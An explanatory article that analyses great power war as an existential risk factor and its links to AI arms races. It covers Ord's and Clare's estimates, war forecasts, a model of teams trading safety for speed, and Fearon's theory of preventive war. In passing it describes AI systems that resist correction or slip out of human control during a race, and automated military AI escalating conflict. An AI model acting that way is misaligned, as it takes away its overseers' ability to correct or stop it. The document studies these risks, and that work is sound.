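# Great Power War as an Existential Risk Factor and Its Link to AI Arms Races

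## Ord's argument that great power war raises every existential risk

Great power war is direct war between the world's most powerful states, or between blocs of them. A great power is a state with global interests and the military strength to defend them. There is no agreed list of great powers, but most lists include the United States, China and Russia. Wars between great powers, and later the fear of another, shaped much of the twentieth century. The strongest states have not fought each other directly since the Second World War, but 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, estimates in its problem profile *Great power conflict* that there is about a one in three chance of a new great power war over roughly the next 30 years.

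Historians and strategists usually measure the damage from a great power war in lives, cities and lost output. A few philosophers and researchers have asked whether such a war, or merely the expectation of it, makes humanity more likely to lose its whole future. Expecting war could increase the risk from AI, because states may compete to build more capable AI before their rivals do, and people in a hurry may skimp on safety. This competition is called an AI arms race when the goal is military or strategic advantage.

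Much of this discussion starts from *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, then at Oxford University. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This could be extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers, or a dystopia it can never escape. An existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. The Second World War, which killed between 50 and 80 million people, came nowhere near being one.

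### The estimates, and what a risk factor is

Ord gives his best guess at the chance that each of several dangers will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other risks from human activity, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 | 2% |
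| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| All natural risks together | about 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Total | 1 in 6 | 16.7% |

The rows add up to about 19%, more than Ord's total, because he rounds heavily and because humanity can lose its future only once. Unaligned AI is, roughly, AI whose aims conflict with those of the people it is supposed to serve.

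Great power war has no row of its own. Ord thought it fit awkwardly in such a list because humanity would be destroyed by something the war made worse, such as an engineered pathogen, rather than by the war itself. But a list without war would miss a good deal, so he borrowed a method from public health, a field he had worked in earlier. Researchers who study the global burden of disease sort ill health by its immediate cause, such as cancer or heart attacks. They also estimate how much ill health would vanish if nobody smoked. Although smoking is not a disease, they can measure its effect in the same units.

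Ord's name for whatever plays the part of smoking is an existential risk factor: something that raises the probability of existential catastrophe, often by making several separate risks worse. He measures one by comparing two worlds. If X is an existential catastrophe and f is the level of the factor, the factor contributes

Pr(X | f at its present level) − Pr(X | f at its lowest achievable level).

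The first term is easy to misread. It is the risk as things stand, with whatever chance of war the century actually holds, and not the risk once a war has begun. Suppose war had even odds over the century, and suppose only actual fighting did any harm. For war to contribute 1.7 percentage points, the risk would then have to be 15% in a century without a great power war and about 18.3% in a century with one. (The even odds are an assumption for the sake of the sum, not a figure of Ord's.)

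### How war would raise the other risks

In his book, Ord briefly describes three ways that great power war would raise existential risk. It would increase the danger from weapons, including the nuclear and biological ones that states can already build and any others they invent in the meantime. It would destroy the trust that countries need to manage climate change or develop AI safely. It would also bring new weapons sooner. Scientists built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War and the far more powerful hydrogen bomb during the Cold War. War would not affect every risk equally. For example, it would not make an asteroid impact more likely.

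Ord uses history to gauge the size of the effect, judging that the threat of great power war caused most of last century's existential risk. He then asks readers how much of their own estimate of existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear if they knew the great powers would not fight each other. His answer is about a tenth. In an interview about the book, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he asked the same question using a hypothetical button that abolishes great power war. He based his estimate of a tenth on countries cooperating more and building fewer weapons.

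In this passage of the book, Ord writes only half a sentence about AI, saying that a breakdown in trust would make it harder to coordinate on safe development. He does not discuss an AI race there, or how hostile states might build dangerous AI in a hurry.

Brian Tse had already linked great power conflict to a technology race in a talk at a 2018 London conference for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. He counted the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as the great powers and compared conflict between them to tobacco, which can kill in many ways. He argued that wars speed up technology, partly through public money, and make governments more willing to take risks to develop it first. His example was India, which began a nuclear weapons programme after its 1962 war with China. If that pattern repeats with advanced AI, the competitors may sacrifice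 safety research for speed.

Later writers built on the same idea. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) adds that even without a war, worse relations could make coordination harder and push countries into technological competition. *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*, from the donor advisory organisation Founders Pledge, goes further and treats such competition as a root driver of catastrophic risk, because it leads governments to race, grow paranoid about each other's intentions and build secretive bureaucracies. These arguments are plausible, but none of them includes any measurements. Whether hostility produces reckless AI development is a question for the theory of arms races, which Ord does not discuss.

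### Where the tenth would have to come from

A tenth of one in six is one in 60, or about 1.7 percentage points. That is about 170 times Ord's figure for all natural risks combined, which is why he thinks governments and people choosing careers may do better to work on peace between the great powers than on detecting asteroids. It is also larger than his guess of between 0.1% and 1% for climate change as a risk factor.

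Ord's table puts the existential risk from nuclear war, the danger most people first associate with great power war, at 0.1 percentage points. Even if abolishing great power war removed all of that risk, about 1.6 points of the estimated reduction would still be unaccounted for, so nearly all of the effect has to come through other risks.

Ord does not say which risks account for the remaining 1.6 percentage points, so these figures are only an illustration. If AI accounted for all of them, its risk would have to fall from 10% to about 8.4%. Ord's 10% combines roughly even odds that humanity creates something more intelligent than itself this century with a one in five chance that humanity then loses control of its future. If peace left the first figure unchanged, the second would have to fall from 20% to about 17%. That drop is not far-fetched for a world in which no government feared losing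 a war to a rival's AI, but it is not obvious either. If the 1.6 points were instead spread proportionally over AI, engineered pandemics and the two catch-all categories, each risk would have to fall by about a twelfth, which would leave AI at roughly 9.2%.

Some such split is hard to avoid. In the same interview, Koehler suggested that a risk factor does the most damage by raising the biggest risks, and Ord agreed. He is wary of scenarios that require two unlikely disasters to coincide, because two independent events with a one-in-a-hundred chance each have only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of both happening. A modest increase in a large risk adds far more danger. So anyone who accepts both Ord's estimate of a tenth and his table of risks is more or less committed to the view that great power war matters mainly through AI, pathogens and weapons nobody has invented yet.

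Tse cited a conference at Oxford where academics put the chance of extinction through nuclear war this century at 1%. That is ten times Ord's estimate for nuclear war, which covers a wider class of outcomes. If the 1% figure is right, nuclear war alone could account for more than half of the 1.7 percentage points, and the argument would depend much less on AI.

The contributions of different factors can overlap, so they need not sum to the total risk. For example, if two points of risk lie entirely in futures where hostile governments race to build AI with no outside inspection, then either ending the hostility or introducing effective inspections would remove both points. Doing both would still remove only two. As Ord told Wiblin and colleagues, each button's value is calculated as if nobody had pressed any of the others. Adding the 1.7 points for war to the 10% for AI would therefore be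 a mistake, since much of the first may already be included in the second.

### How well the argument holds up

Critics of the book's sixth chapter, where Ord makes this argument, object first that its numbers rest on intuition. They are right, especially about the estimate of a tenth for great power war. Ord can draw on physical models and a long record of impacts to estimate the risk from asteroids, but to estimate the effect of abolishing great power war he has only his own judgement and one century of history, in which no existential catastrophe occurred. Experts have a poor record of forecasting political events even a few years ahead, and nobody will ever be able to check whether his estimate was right.

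Ord replies that vagueness is worse. "I'd love to be pinned down," he writes, so that others can see his estimates and improve on them. He asks readers to trust only the order of magnitude, and says each figure in the table could easily be three times too high or too low. Even that looked overconfident to MichaelA, who argued in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* that uncertainty about whole orders of magnitude might remain appropriate after all the research Ord had done. If the contribution of war were ten times smaller, it would still exceed all natural risks combined by a factor of about 17, but its rank against climate change or engineered pandemics is much less certain.

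The tenth is a share of Ord's one in six estimate of total risk, which *Critical Review of The Precipice* disputes. AI makes up roughly ten percentage points of that total. Someone who thinks the total is closer to one in 60 and keeps the same proportion would put war's contribution at 0.17 points. It is also unclear what the AI row covers. MichaelA could not tell whether it includes harm from AI that faithfully serves a power-hungry government, or AI that upsets the balance of nuclear deterrence without any ill intent of its own. This ambiguity matters little for most purposes but a lot for great power war, because those are the harms one would expect from states preparing to fight. If the 10% estimate for AI excludes them, war adds to the risk in another way that the illustration above leaves out.

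The critics' second complaint is that the chapter has little on tractability, meaning how much good an extra effort would do. Ord suggests that people who have no idea which risks are easier to reduce should spread resources in proportion to the size of each. But we do have some idea about war. Governments already have strong reasons to keep the peace, and diplomats, armies and international bodies have worked at it for generations, so one more researcher may change very little. Tse called solvability the part of the case he was least sure of. Ord does say plainly in the book that raw probabilities do not settle what anyone should work on. In the interview he also called the idea of risk factors dangerous, because it could tempt people to relabel whatever they already cared about as work on existential risk. He said that almost everything affects a factor as broad as world peace, and that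 any one contribution to it may be tiny.

Another objection is that the line between a risk and a risk factor is unclear. *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, a discussion thread, argues that it depends on who is asking. Someone working on biological policy will treat great power conflict as an outside factor, while someone trying to prevent a nuclear war between India and Pakistan will treat bioterrorism as one. Ord's own work treats climate change as both. But his measure does not need a sharp line, because it is the change in total existential risk if the thing were removed, which makes sense for an asteroid as well as a war. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adopts his definition, with great power war as the stock example, and applies it to AI systems that already exist, which suggests the concept is usable even without a sharp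 line.

The harder problem, to my mind the one the literature should worry about, would be what exactly the button removes.

Ord counts the Cold War as a cold example of great power war and speaks of the current level of threat, so he seems to include the fear of war as well as the fighting. Even if no war happens, governments that fear one may go on arming, keeping secrets and racing to build AI for the whole hundred years. They have a reason to stop only if everyone knows that no war will happen. Most of the ways great power war matters for AI depend on the fear of war, so Ord's estimate of a tenth is believable mainly if it assumes this shared knowledge, which is a much stronger condition than the absence of war.

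### What had changed by 2024

In *The Precipice*, Ord wrote that war between great powers this decade seemed "almost unthinkable", though he added that a century is a long time. He quoted the passage in *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, and said that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had since brought nuclear powers substantially closer to the brink. Some people in the West had called for a no-fly zone, which could have led to a shooting war between American and Russian forces, and both governments had sharpened their nuclear rhetoric. Ord did not think the situation was as bad as the Cuban missile crisis, and the tension had eased from its peak, but it was markedly worse than anyone had expected when he was writing the book. Strictly, his forecast still stood, because a proxy war is not a great power war, but the threat of one had grown, and that threat is part of what he was trying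 to measure.

Ord was also worried about New START, the treaty that limited the long-range nuclear weapons the United States and Russia deployed. The Biden administration had extended it at the last minute in 2021, and its terms allowed no second extension. Any successor would have needed negotiations between two governments on opposite sides of a proxy war. The treaty expired in February 2026. In 2024, Ord thought that stockpiles, which had fallen since 1986, would most likely start to rise. One reason he kept the nuclear figure in his table as low as 0.1 points was that nobody knew of a scientific pathway from arsenals of the present size to human extinction. Much larger arsenals would weaken that reason. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had also pulled out of the field.

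Ord said of AI that "the racing is bad," but the race he described was mostly between companies. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had been competing for some years, and in 2023 Microsoft and Google joined in with far more money and, he feared, less understanding of the danger. He discussed rivalry between states more briefly. When he wrote his book, the US government was talking about a possible race with China but doing little about it. In October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced chips to keep China from getting them. He weighed this against governments' new interest in AI safety, including the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which 28 countries and the European Union signed. China and the United States both signed, so bad relations had not ruled out every kind of cooperation.

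Ord gave no new numbers. He judged that nuclear risk had risen, climate risk had fallen, and the changes for pandemics and AI were mixed, but he had rounded most of his earlier estimates to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed by that much. He did not revisit his estimate that great power war accounts for about a tenth of existential risk. Because the rounding is so coarse, that contribution could double without changing any figure in his table.

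## Clare's attempt to estimate the risk from great power war

Ord gave a single figure for the risk from great power war and did not break it down. Stephen Clare, a researcher with no academic training in international relations, tried to estimate the risk by breaking it into parts. He read up on the field, spoke to about 20 experts and built a small probabilistic model, which he described in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (Clare, 2022). He counted the United States, China, India and Russia as great powers. He included India because of its growth and Russia mainly because of its nuclear arsenal, though he called Russia an arguable case.

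Clare put the chance of a serious, direct war between great powers by 2100 at about 35%, and the chance of one deadlier than the Second World War at about 10%. He estimated a 1% to 2% chance of an existential disaster due to great power war. He expected further research to change some of his inputs by a factor of ten.

### Three routes to catastrophe

International tension, which Clare defines as a shared worry about an imminent conflict, can do damage even without a war. Like Ord and Tse, he thinks it hinders cooperation and speeds up dangerous technology. But he also saw ways it might help. A divided world tries more than one policy, so one government's mistake is less likely to be everybody's, and frightened states build defences as well as weapons. He could not tell whether the harms or the benefits would be larger, so he left the effects of tension without war out of his model.

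A war could also cause the catastrophe directly. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, so a war would have to be some 30 times as deadly by that measure to kill everyone. Nuclear weapons are the obvious candidate, but someone would have to use them on a large scale, and the smoke would then have to cause a severe nuclear winter, with years of cold and failed harvests. Both steps are doubtful, and Clare puts the probability of the second at about 5%. He worries far more about weapons that nobody has invented yet. The historian Ian Morris guesses that Western states' capacity to make war grew fifty-fold during the twentieth century, and few people in the early 1930s could have foreseen the hydrogen bomb.

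Finally, humanity might survive the war but lose its future afterwards. Clare gives a 1% chance that a great power war leads to a worldwide totalitarian takeover, and a 1% chance that such a regime then lasts permanently, for a combined chance of 1 in 10,000. He gives about the same odds that a second disaster kills the weakened survivors. A reader pointed out that the world might also build its most dangerous technology during the century in which it recovers. Clare admitted he had been assuming that other developments would stop during the recovery, so his odds here are probably too low.

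### Working through the weapons chain

More than 99% of the risk in Clare's model comes through future weapons. The total is therefore only as reliable as his guesses about whether anyone will invent such weapons, whether they will be deployed, and whether deployment would end in existential catastrophe. A state might deploy a weapon that could destroy the state itself because weapons can behave differently in battle than in tests, and because a government that is losing a war may take chances it would otherwise refuse. Another motive raised in the same reader thread is deterrence, on the reasoning that the surest way to deter an attack is to build a system that really would destroy the world in response.

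Clare puts the chance of invention above 50%. He puts the chance of deployment at 30% to 70% if there is a great power war and 5% to 30% if there is not. He puts the chance of catastrophe after deployment at 0.5% to 25% with a war, when states would probably use the weapons more widely, and 0.1% to 15% without one. The table takes one value from each range for illustration, and these values are not Clare's central estimates.

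| Step | Century with a great power war | Century without one |
|---|---|---|
| States invent the weapons | 60% | 60% |
| Someone deploys them | 50% | 15% |
| Deployment causes an existential catastrophe | 5% | 2% |
| All three happen | 1.5% | 0.18% |

If the chance of war is 35%, the total risk is 0.35 × 1.5% + 0.65 × 0.18%, or about 0.64%.

Of that risk, 0.18 percentage points would remain even if peace were certain, because states can invent terrible weapons and lose control of them in peacetime. War adds the other 0.46 percentage points, about 72% of the total, and only this part is the contribution of a risk factor in Ord's sense. Clare describes his 1% to 2% as the risk due to great power war, but he built it from both columns, so it overstates how much preventing war would reduce the risk.

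The last step affects the result most, and Clare knows least about it. Moving it from one end of his range to the other, with everything else fixed, raises the risk in a century with a war from 0.15% to 7.5%. The example comes out below his estimate of 1% to 2% partly because his ranges extend much further above the values in the table than below them, so averaging over a whole range gives a higher result. Doubling both figures for the last step brings the total to about 1.3%.

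### Does the result match Ord's?

In a footnote, Clare says his result "lines up nicely" with Ord's estimate of a tenth of all existential risk, or about 1.7 percentage points. On size alone, the two figures do agree. If war accounts for 72% of Clare's total, as in the example, his 1% to 2% becomes roughly 0.7 to 1.4 points. That is a little below Ord's figure and within the factor of three by which Ord thinks his own numbers could be wrong.

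Ord's and Clare's estimates cover different things. Ord's tenth includes the effects of fear and lost cooperation, which Clare's number omits because they belong, like AI races, to the tension route he left out. His chain includes AI only as a weapon. The risk he left out could be larger than all the risk he counted. If tension raised Ord's 10% risk from AI to 11%, it would add one percentage point, more than twice what war adds in the example.

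If Clare is right about weapons and Ord is right about cooperation, great power war should contribute more risk than Clare estimates. Even if Ord's total is right, Clare reached a similar total from different components after reading Ord, so I would give their agreement little weight. Founders Pledge has since examined the missing route, listing seven ways technological competition could raise or lower catastrophic risk, including accidents and the spread of dangerous technology. It expects most of them to raise the risk but is very unsure about their size and, for some, even their direction.

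### How likely is a war?

*How likely is World War III?* (Clare, 2022), published twelve days after the model, puts the chance of great power war this century at 45%, up from 35% in the model. The difference reflects a long argument about how to interpret the years since 1945.

Over the past five centuries there have been about two great power wars per century, or a 2% chance each year. At that rate, the probability of another before 2100 is nearly 80%. But none has happened since the Second World War, unless one counts Korea, where Chinese and American troops fought each other until 1953. The historian John Lewis Gaddis named this period the Long Peace, and the psychologist Steven Pinker popularized the idea, as Tse (2018) recounts in *Risks from Great Power Conflicts*. If the yearly risk had stayed at 2%, the chance of going 77 years without a great power war would have been 21% (0.98^77).

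The political scientist Bear Braumoeller thought luck was enough to explain the absence of a world war since 1945. In *Only the Dead* he found no clear long-run decline in how often states fight, and by his preferred measure the Cold War was more violent than any other period since 1800 except the world wars. Pinker and others believe the danger did fall. Clare finds nuclear deterrence one of the more convincing causes they propose. Trade helps, but by one estimate growing trade between the United States and China cut their risk of conflict by only 27%, and world trade was at a record high just before the First World War. Democracies rarely fight each other, but this cannot explain why the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war, since the Soviet Union was not a democracy.

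Before accounting for the peace since 1945, Clare gave 65% probability to a constant risk and 35% to a durable peace. The 77 years without a war reversed those weights, because such a long peace is much more likely if the peace is durable. His figures imply a yearly risk of about 0.4% under a durable peace, which makes a war by 2100 about 27% likely. Averaging this with the 79% chance under constant risk, using the new weights, gives 0.65 × 27% + 0.35 × 79%, or 45%. Starting with 80% on constant risk would raise the estimate to 55%, and starting with 40% would lower it to 35%, so the risk is serious even for someone who mostly believes in the durable peace.

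Clare later wrote the 80,000 Hours profile that gives a one in three chance of great power war before 2050. The estimate covers any conflict with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year and one of his four powers on each side, so it includes wars much smaller than a world war, such as a border war between China and India.

The most useful current forecasts of great power war come from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. In September 2026, forecasters there gave a 22% chance of a "World War Three" before 2050, defined as a war that kills more than ten million people and involves a large part of the world's economy or population. They put the chance of a US-China war before 2035 at 15% in November 2025, up from 10% that January (TomL, 2021). In October 2025, they gave a 10% chance of a US-Russia war before 2050 (Stevens, 2021), half the figure Clare quoted in 2023. In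 January 2025, they gave a 15% chance of a war between China and India by 2035.

One Metaculus question that Clare used, *When will be the next "Great Power" war?* (Barnett, 2020), has been officially resolved as 21 April 2024. It counted any war between two of the world's ten biggest military spenders, and Ukraine had presumably just joined that list. Hardly anyone would say that a great power war began that day. A replacement question defines great powers by economic output, population or a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. In November 2025, its median answer was April 2045, based on forecasts from only 19 people.

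Strategists sound more pessimistic than forecasters. In *Welcome to 2036* (2026), a survey by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, 40% of respondents expected another world war within ten years. The companion publication, *Global Foresight 2036*, describes the sample as 447 people from 72 countries, about half of them American. Semafor's *Fears of global war grow among security experts* (2025) reports that the share was also 40% a year earlier, when the question asked about a conflict among great powers on several fronts. These shares can't be read as probabilities of war, because they don't show how likely each respondent thought it was. If 40% of respondents thought the chance was 55% and the rest thought it was 5%, their average forecast would be 25%.

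Two forecasts of US-China relations, one from each country, are less alarming. In *How Likely Is a War With China?*, Hooper (2026), an American lieutenant general, considers a major war unlikely in the near term but expects tension to stay high. In *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong*, Yan (2026), a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, expects intense but managed competition, with a lower risk of direct war. If they are right, the next decade will be tense but peaceful, a situation for which Clare's model has no number.

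### How bad could it get?

Braumoeller also studied how large wars become. Most are small. In the dataset he used, which covers 95 wars between states since 1816, the median war killed 8,000 soldiers, while the Second World War killed nearly 17 million. He modelled their sizes with a power law, under which wars become rarer by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in deaths. The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson had earlier put that factor at about three.

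Eight billion battle deaths would be about 470 times the toll of the Second World War, the largest in a set of 95 wars. If wars become three times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths, roughly 1 in 1,800 wars would be that large. Braumoeller's fitted model gives odds of 1 in 3,300 for any given war. In *How bad could a war get?*, Clare and Martin (2022) multiplied his odds by the number of wars they expected this century. There has been about one war between states every two years. At that rate, a century would bring about 50 wars and, by Braumoeller's odds, a 1.5% chance of extinction.

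In the 80,000 Hours profile, Clare says this estimate is too high, although the method has errors in both directions. The data include wars fought with cannons and horses, which probably understate what modern weapons can do. They also leave out civilian deaths, and if one civilian died for every soldier, about four billion battle deaths would be enough to kill everyone. But the estimate depends on extrapolating to a war more than a hundred times larger than any on record. For such a war to cause extinction, leaders would have to keep fighting while their own populations died out, and the killing would have to reach even the most remote islands. Other curves also fit the data well, and most of them imply that giant wars are much rarer.

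*Can a war cause human extinction*, a reply to Clare's estimate, measures annual war deaths as a share of world population, which is what matters for extinction. Clare objected that scholars of international relations very rarely measure them this way. He also wanted an adjustment because a third of the wars in the dataset came before 1900, when he thinks a world war was not yet possible.

To get a lower figure, Clare estimated the risk weapon by weapon. 80,000 Hours puts the direct existential risk from nuclear weapons over the next century at about 0.01%, and he assigned half of that, 0.005%, to major wars. He then assumed the same 0.005% for each of bioweapons, AI, other future weapons and conventional war, for a total of 0.025%. Taking the statistical approach into account as well, he settled on 0.025% to 1% for an extinction-level war. He guessed that lasting damage from smaller wars,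 such as a collapse of civilisation or worse institutions afterwards, adds about as much again. His final range is therefore 0.05% to 2% over the century, a fortyfold spread.

The range covers only harm that follows directly from the war. Clare notes that a breakdown in international coordination might also make someone more likely to deploy a catastrophically dangerous AI system by accident, but he does not count this. Both his estimates therefore leave out the main way great power rivalry would affect AI development.

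Clare guesses that reducing the chance of conflict by a given amount is at least ten times harder than reducing a specific risk, such as a biological catastrophe, by the same amount. In the United States alone, perhaps 13,000 people already work on the relevant problems. But less conflict would lower five risks at once, which cuts the disadvantage to about a factor of two. He therefore advises most people to work on a specific risk unless they would be two or three times more effective working on war. A factor of two is small compared with the uncertainty in the rest of his estimate, and the advice could easily reverse if tension between great powers does much to raise the risk from AI.

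### Smaller states and smaller wars

Several of the academics Clare consulted "kind of hated" his 2022 model. They complained that his diagram runs in only one direction, with no feedback, whereas a new weapon can frighten a rival, which raises tension and leads to more weapons. The model also leaves out every state except the great powers. A smaller state could build weapons of mass destruction, and a regional quarrel can draw in the great powers, as one in the Balkans did in 1914. Clare accepted both points. He had left out smaller states mostly for practical reasons, but also because he thought most of the risk came from great powers dealing directly with each other.

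Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, challenge that belief. They study every other kind of armed conflict, including civil wars, proxy wars and a great power's war against a smaller state. They test the common view that, as AI improves, these conflicts matter far less for catastrophic risk than great power war, against the alternative that the two are within a factor of ten of each other. They propose that more of these smaller conflicts would make great power war more likely and would increase the expected harm from both catastrophic terrorism and loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer direct, correct or stop powerful AI systems. For each hypothesis, they map the causes and, where the evidence allows, break the risk into factors to multiply together. They then use history and published research to judge how likely each factor is to rise,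 on a scale of probability phrases from British intelligence.

Kempkey and colleagues make their strongest case on escalation. They multiply the rate of smaller conflicts by the chance that great powers join on opposite sides, the chance that this creates pressure for direct war, and the chance that diplomacy fails to relieve it. None of the Cold War's dozens of proxy wars became a direct war between the superpowers, but they reply that the pressure was high and people managed it, sometimes only barely. Between 1977 and 1984, American warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, nearly three a week, and staff had to assess each one. They fear that AI will speed up fighting until nobody has time to assess such alarms, and that disinformation will make it harder for rivals to trust each other in a crisis. But AI could also improve early warning, and they concede that the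 overall increase in risk may be small.

On terrorism, Kempkey and colleagues argue that fighters learn skills in war zones that they can't learn from a manual, such as how to get a drone past countermeasures. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. Cartel members reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to train, but only after this rise. So far, human skill has spread this way, not AI. Kempkey and colleagues still think more conflict would probably increase the harm from catastrophic terrorism, mainly because more attacks would succeed.

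They do not give a formula for loss of control. An army under pressure might deploy an AI system before it is safe, give it too much authority and fail to notice when it goes wrong. Or commanders might be more cautious, because an unreliable weapon could lose them the war. Both possibilities depend on smaller combatants getting very capable AI.

Kempkey and colleagues conclude that the common view is poorly supported on escalation and terrorism, and that loss of control needs more research. I think their conclusion about escalation and terrorism is too strong. Their ratings express confidence that a risk will rise, not how much it will rise, while the common view is about how much the risks differ in size. They acknowledge that they did not estimate the risk from great power war or compare it numerically with the risk from smaller wars. Some importance may also be counted twice, since a small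 war that matters because it starts a great power war gets its importance from the larger one. Their evidence is a stronger objection to Clare's decision to leave out smaller states. If proxy wars often lead to fighting between great powers, governments cannot use a model that omits them to see where to intervene.

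## How hostility can drive an AI race, and how a race can lead to war

Neither Ord nor Clare put a number on how much hostility between great powers adds to the risk from AI. Competition over AI could also give governments a new reason to fight. There is little direct evidence for either effect, so theorists have relied on simple models and the history of earlier rivalries.

### Trading safety for speed

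Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of a race to create the first very powerful AI. The competing teams could be companies or countries. The model uses these quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability. Chance sets it somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
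- *e* is enmity, or how much each team minds a rival winning. At 0, a team does not care who wins. At 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's works, and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster.

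In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Suppose they all start with the same level of safety, and one of them considers cutting it by a tiny amount, ε. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Beating a rival is worth s × e more than losing to it, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, at an expected cost of ε/n. The teams stop adjusting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

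s = µ/(en).

If µ is at least as large as en, cutting safety does not pay and every team chooses s = 1.

With two teams and µ = 0.5, an enmity of 1 gives s = 0.5/2 = 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. The table compares this with lower levels of enmity, and with two cases in which the teams know more about capabilities.

| Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
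|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 73% | 42% |

These percentages are not forecasts, but they show that less enmity always means less risk. The size of the reduction depends on what the teams know. Reducing enmity from 1 to 0.25 eliminates the risk in the first column but lowers it by only ten percentage points in the second. Teams that know their own capability take risks when it is low, and with µ at 0.5 every team's capability is low.

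Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is far ahead can be careful and still expect to win, but two teams that know they are nearly level both have a strong reason to skimp on safety. Extra competitors usually increase the danger too. A third team would raise the 50% in the first column to 67%. Better relations could therefore help in two ways, by lowering enmity and by letting countries merge their projects.

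### Does safety really cost speed?

The result depends on the model's assumption that safety subtracts from capability. If precautions also made an AI system work better, a team in a hurry would want more of them. A reader raised this objection in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, suggesting that developers need some safety to be effective in the real world. The objection is surely right about faults that show up in ordinary use, since nobody wants a weapon that doesn't respond to commands. It is less convincing about faults that appear only once a system is powerful enough to resist correction, because a team could win the race before discovering them.

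The model also assumes that there is one prize and that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. It leaves out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Some people talked that way during the Cold War, when the slogan was "better dead than Red". The model doesn't account for Clare's observation that frightened states also speed up work on defensive technology, which might limit the damage from whatever the winner builds.

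There is some evidence of the trade-off in the AI industry. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, gives examples of companies cutting corners. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a safety policy that let it relax safeguards if competitors did so. Outside testers typically had days or weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage concedes that better testing methods explain part of the change.

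His examples come from commercial rivalry, so they support the claim that competition erodes safety but don't show that hostility between governments has the same effect. The closest evidence for governments is that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the danger of falling behind competitors, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out.

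### From a race to a war

Rendall and colleagues focus mainly on a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as the most capable people, and then to superintelligence, which would be far better. They describe three dangers for a country that joins such a race: it could lose, it could provoke a war, or everyone could lose control of the AI.

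A race could lead to war by speeding up the automation of armed forces, which would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Governments might even let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several have promised not to, but the Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Dead Hand, and a weaker state that was losing ground might be tempted to do something similar. AI might make more rational decisions than a frightened general, but it might also miss something a person would grasp at once, or be deceived by an adversary. Brundage compares the danger to the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, because automated systems on two sides could react to each other so fast that a war would be under way before anyone understood why.

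A race could also make it harder to judge who is stronger. Satellites can count missiles and estimate the size of a data centre, but, as *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out, they cannot show which algorithms the computers are running. Two governments could therefore both expect to win. James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* gives the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 as an example of rivals disagreeing about their chances. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but it could not explain why it rated its chances that highly without endangering its plans, and Russia would have had no reason to believe it.

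### Why a rising state's promises are not enough

Fearon argues that because war is costly, there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Rational governments may still fail to reach one, mainly because of hidden information or because they can't trust each other to keep to it. The second problem, called a commitment problem, can cause a preventive war, which a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

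Suppose state A is rising and state B is declining, and they disagree over something worth 1 a year to whoever controls it. Each year counts for 90% as much as the year before, so controlling it forever is worth 10. B has a 50% chance of winning a war now, but only a 10% chance from next year on, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.5.

If B attacks now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.5, or 4.5. If it keeps the peace, A can offer it at most everything this year, which is worth 1. From next year, A will be strong enough to demand 95%, leaving B 0.05 a year, which adds only 0.45. Peace is worth at most 1.45 to B, so it attacks. A permanent equal split would be worth 5 to each side and avoid the cost of a war, but no court or police force could make A keep to it once A is stronger.

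In general, Fearon shows that B attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, c is the cost of war to B, and δ is the weight on each year compared with the one before (0.9 in the example). The formula applies as long as A's later demand stops short of everything.

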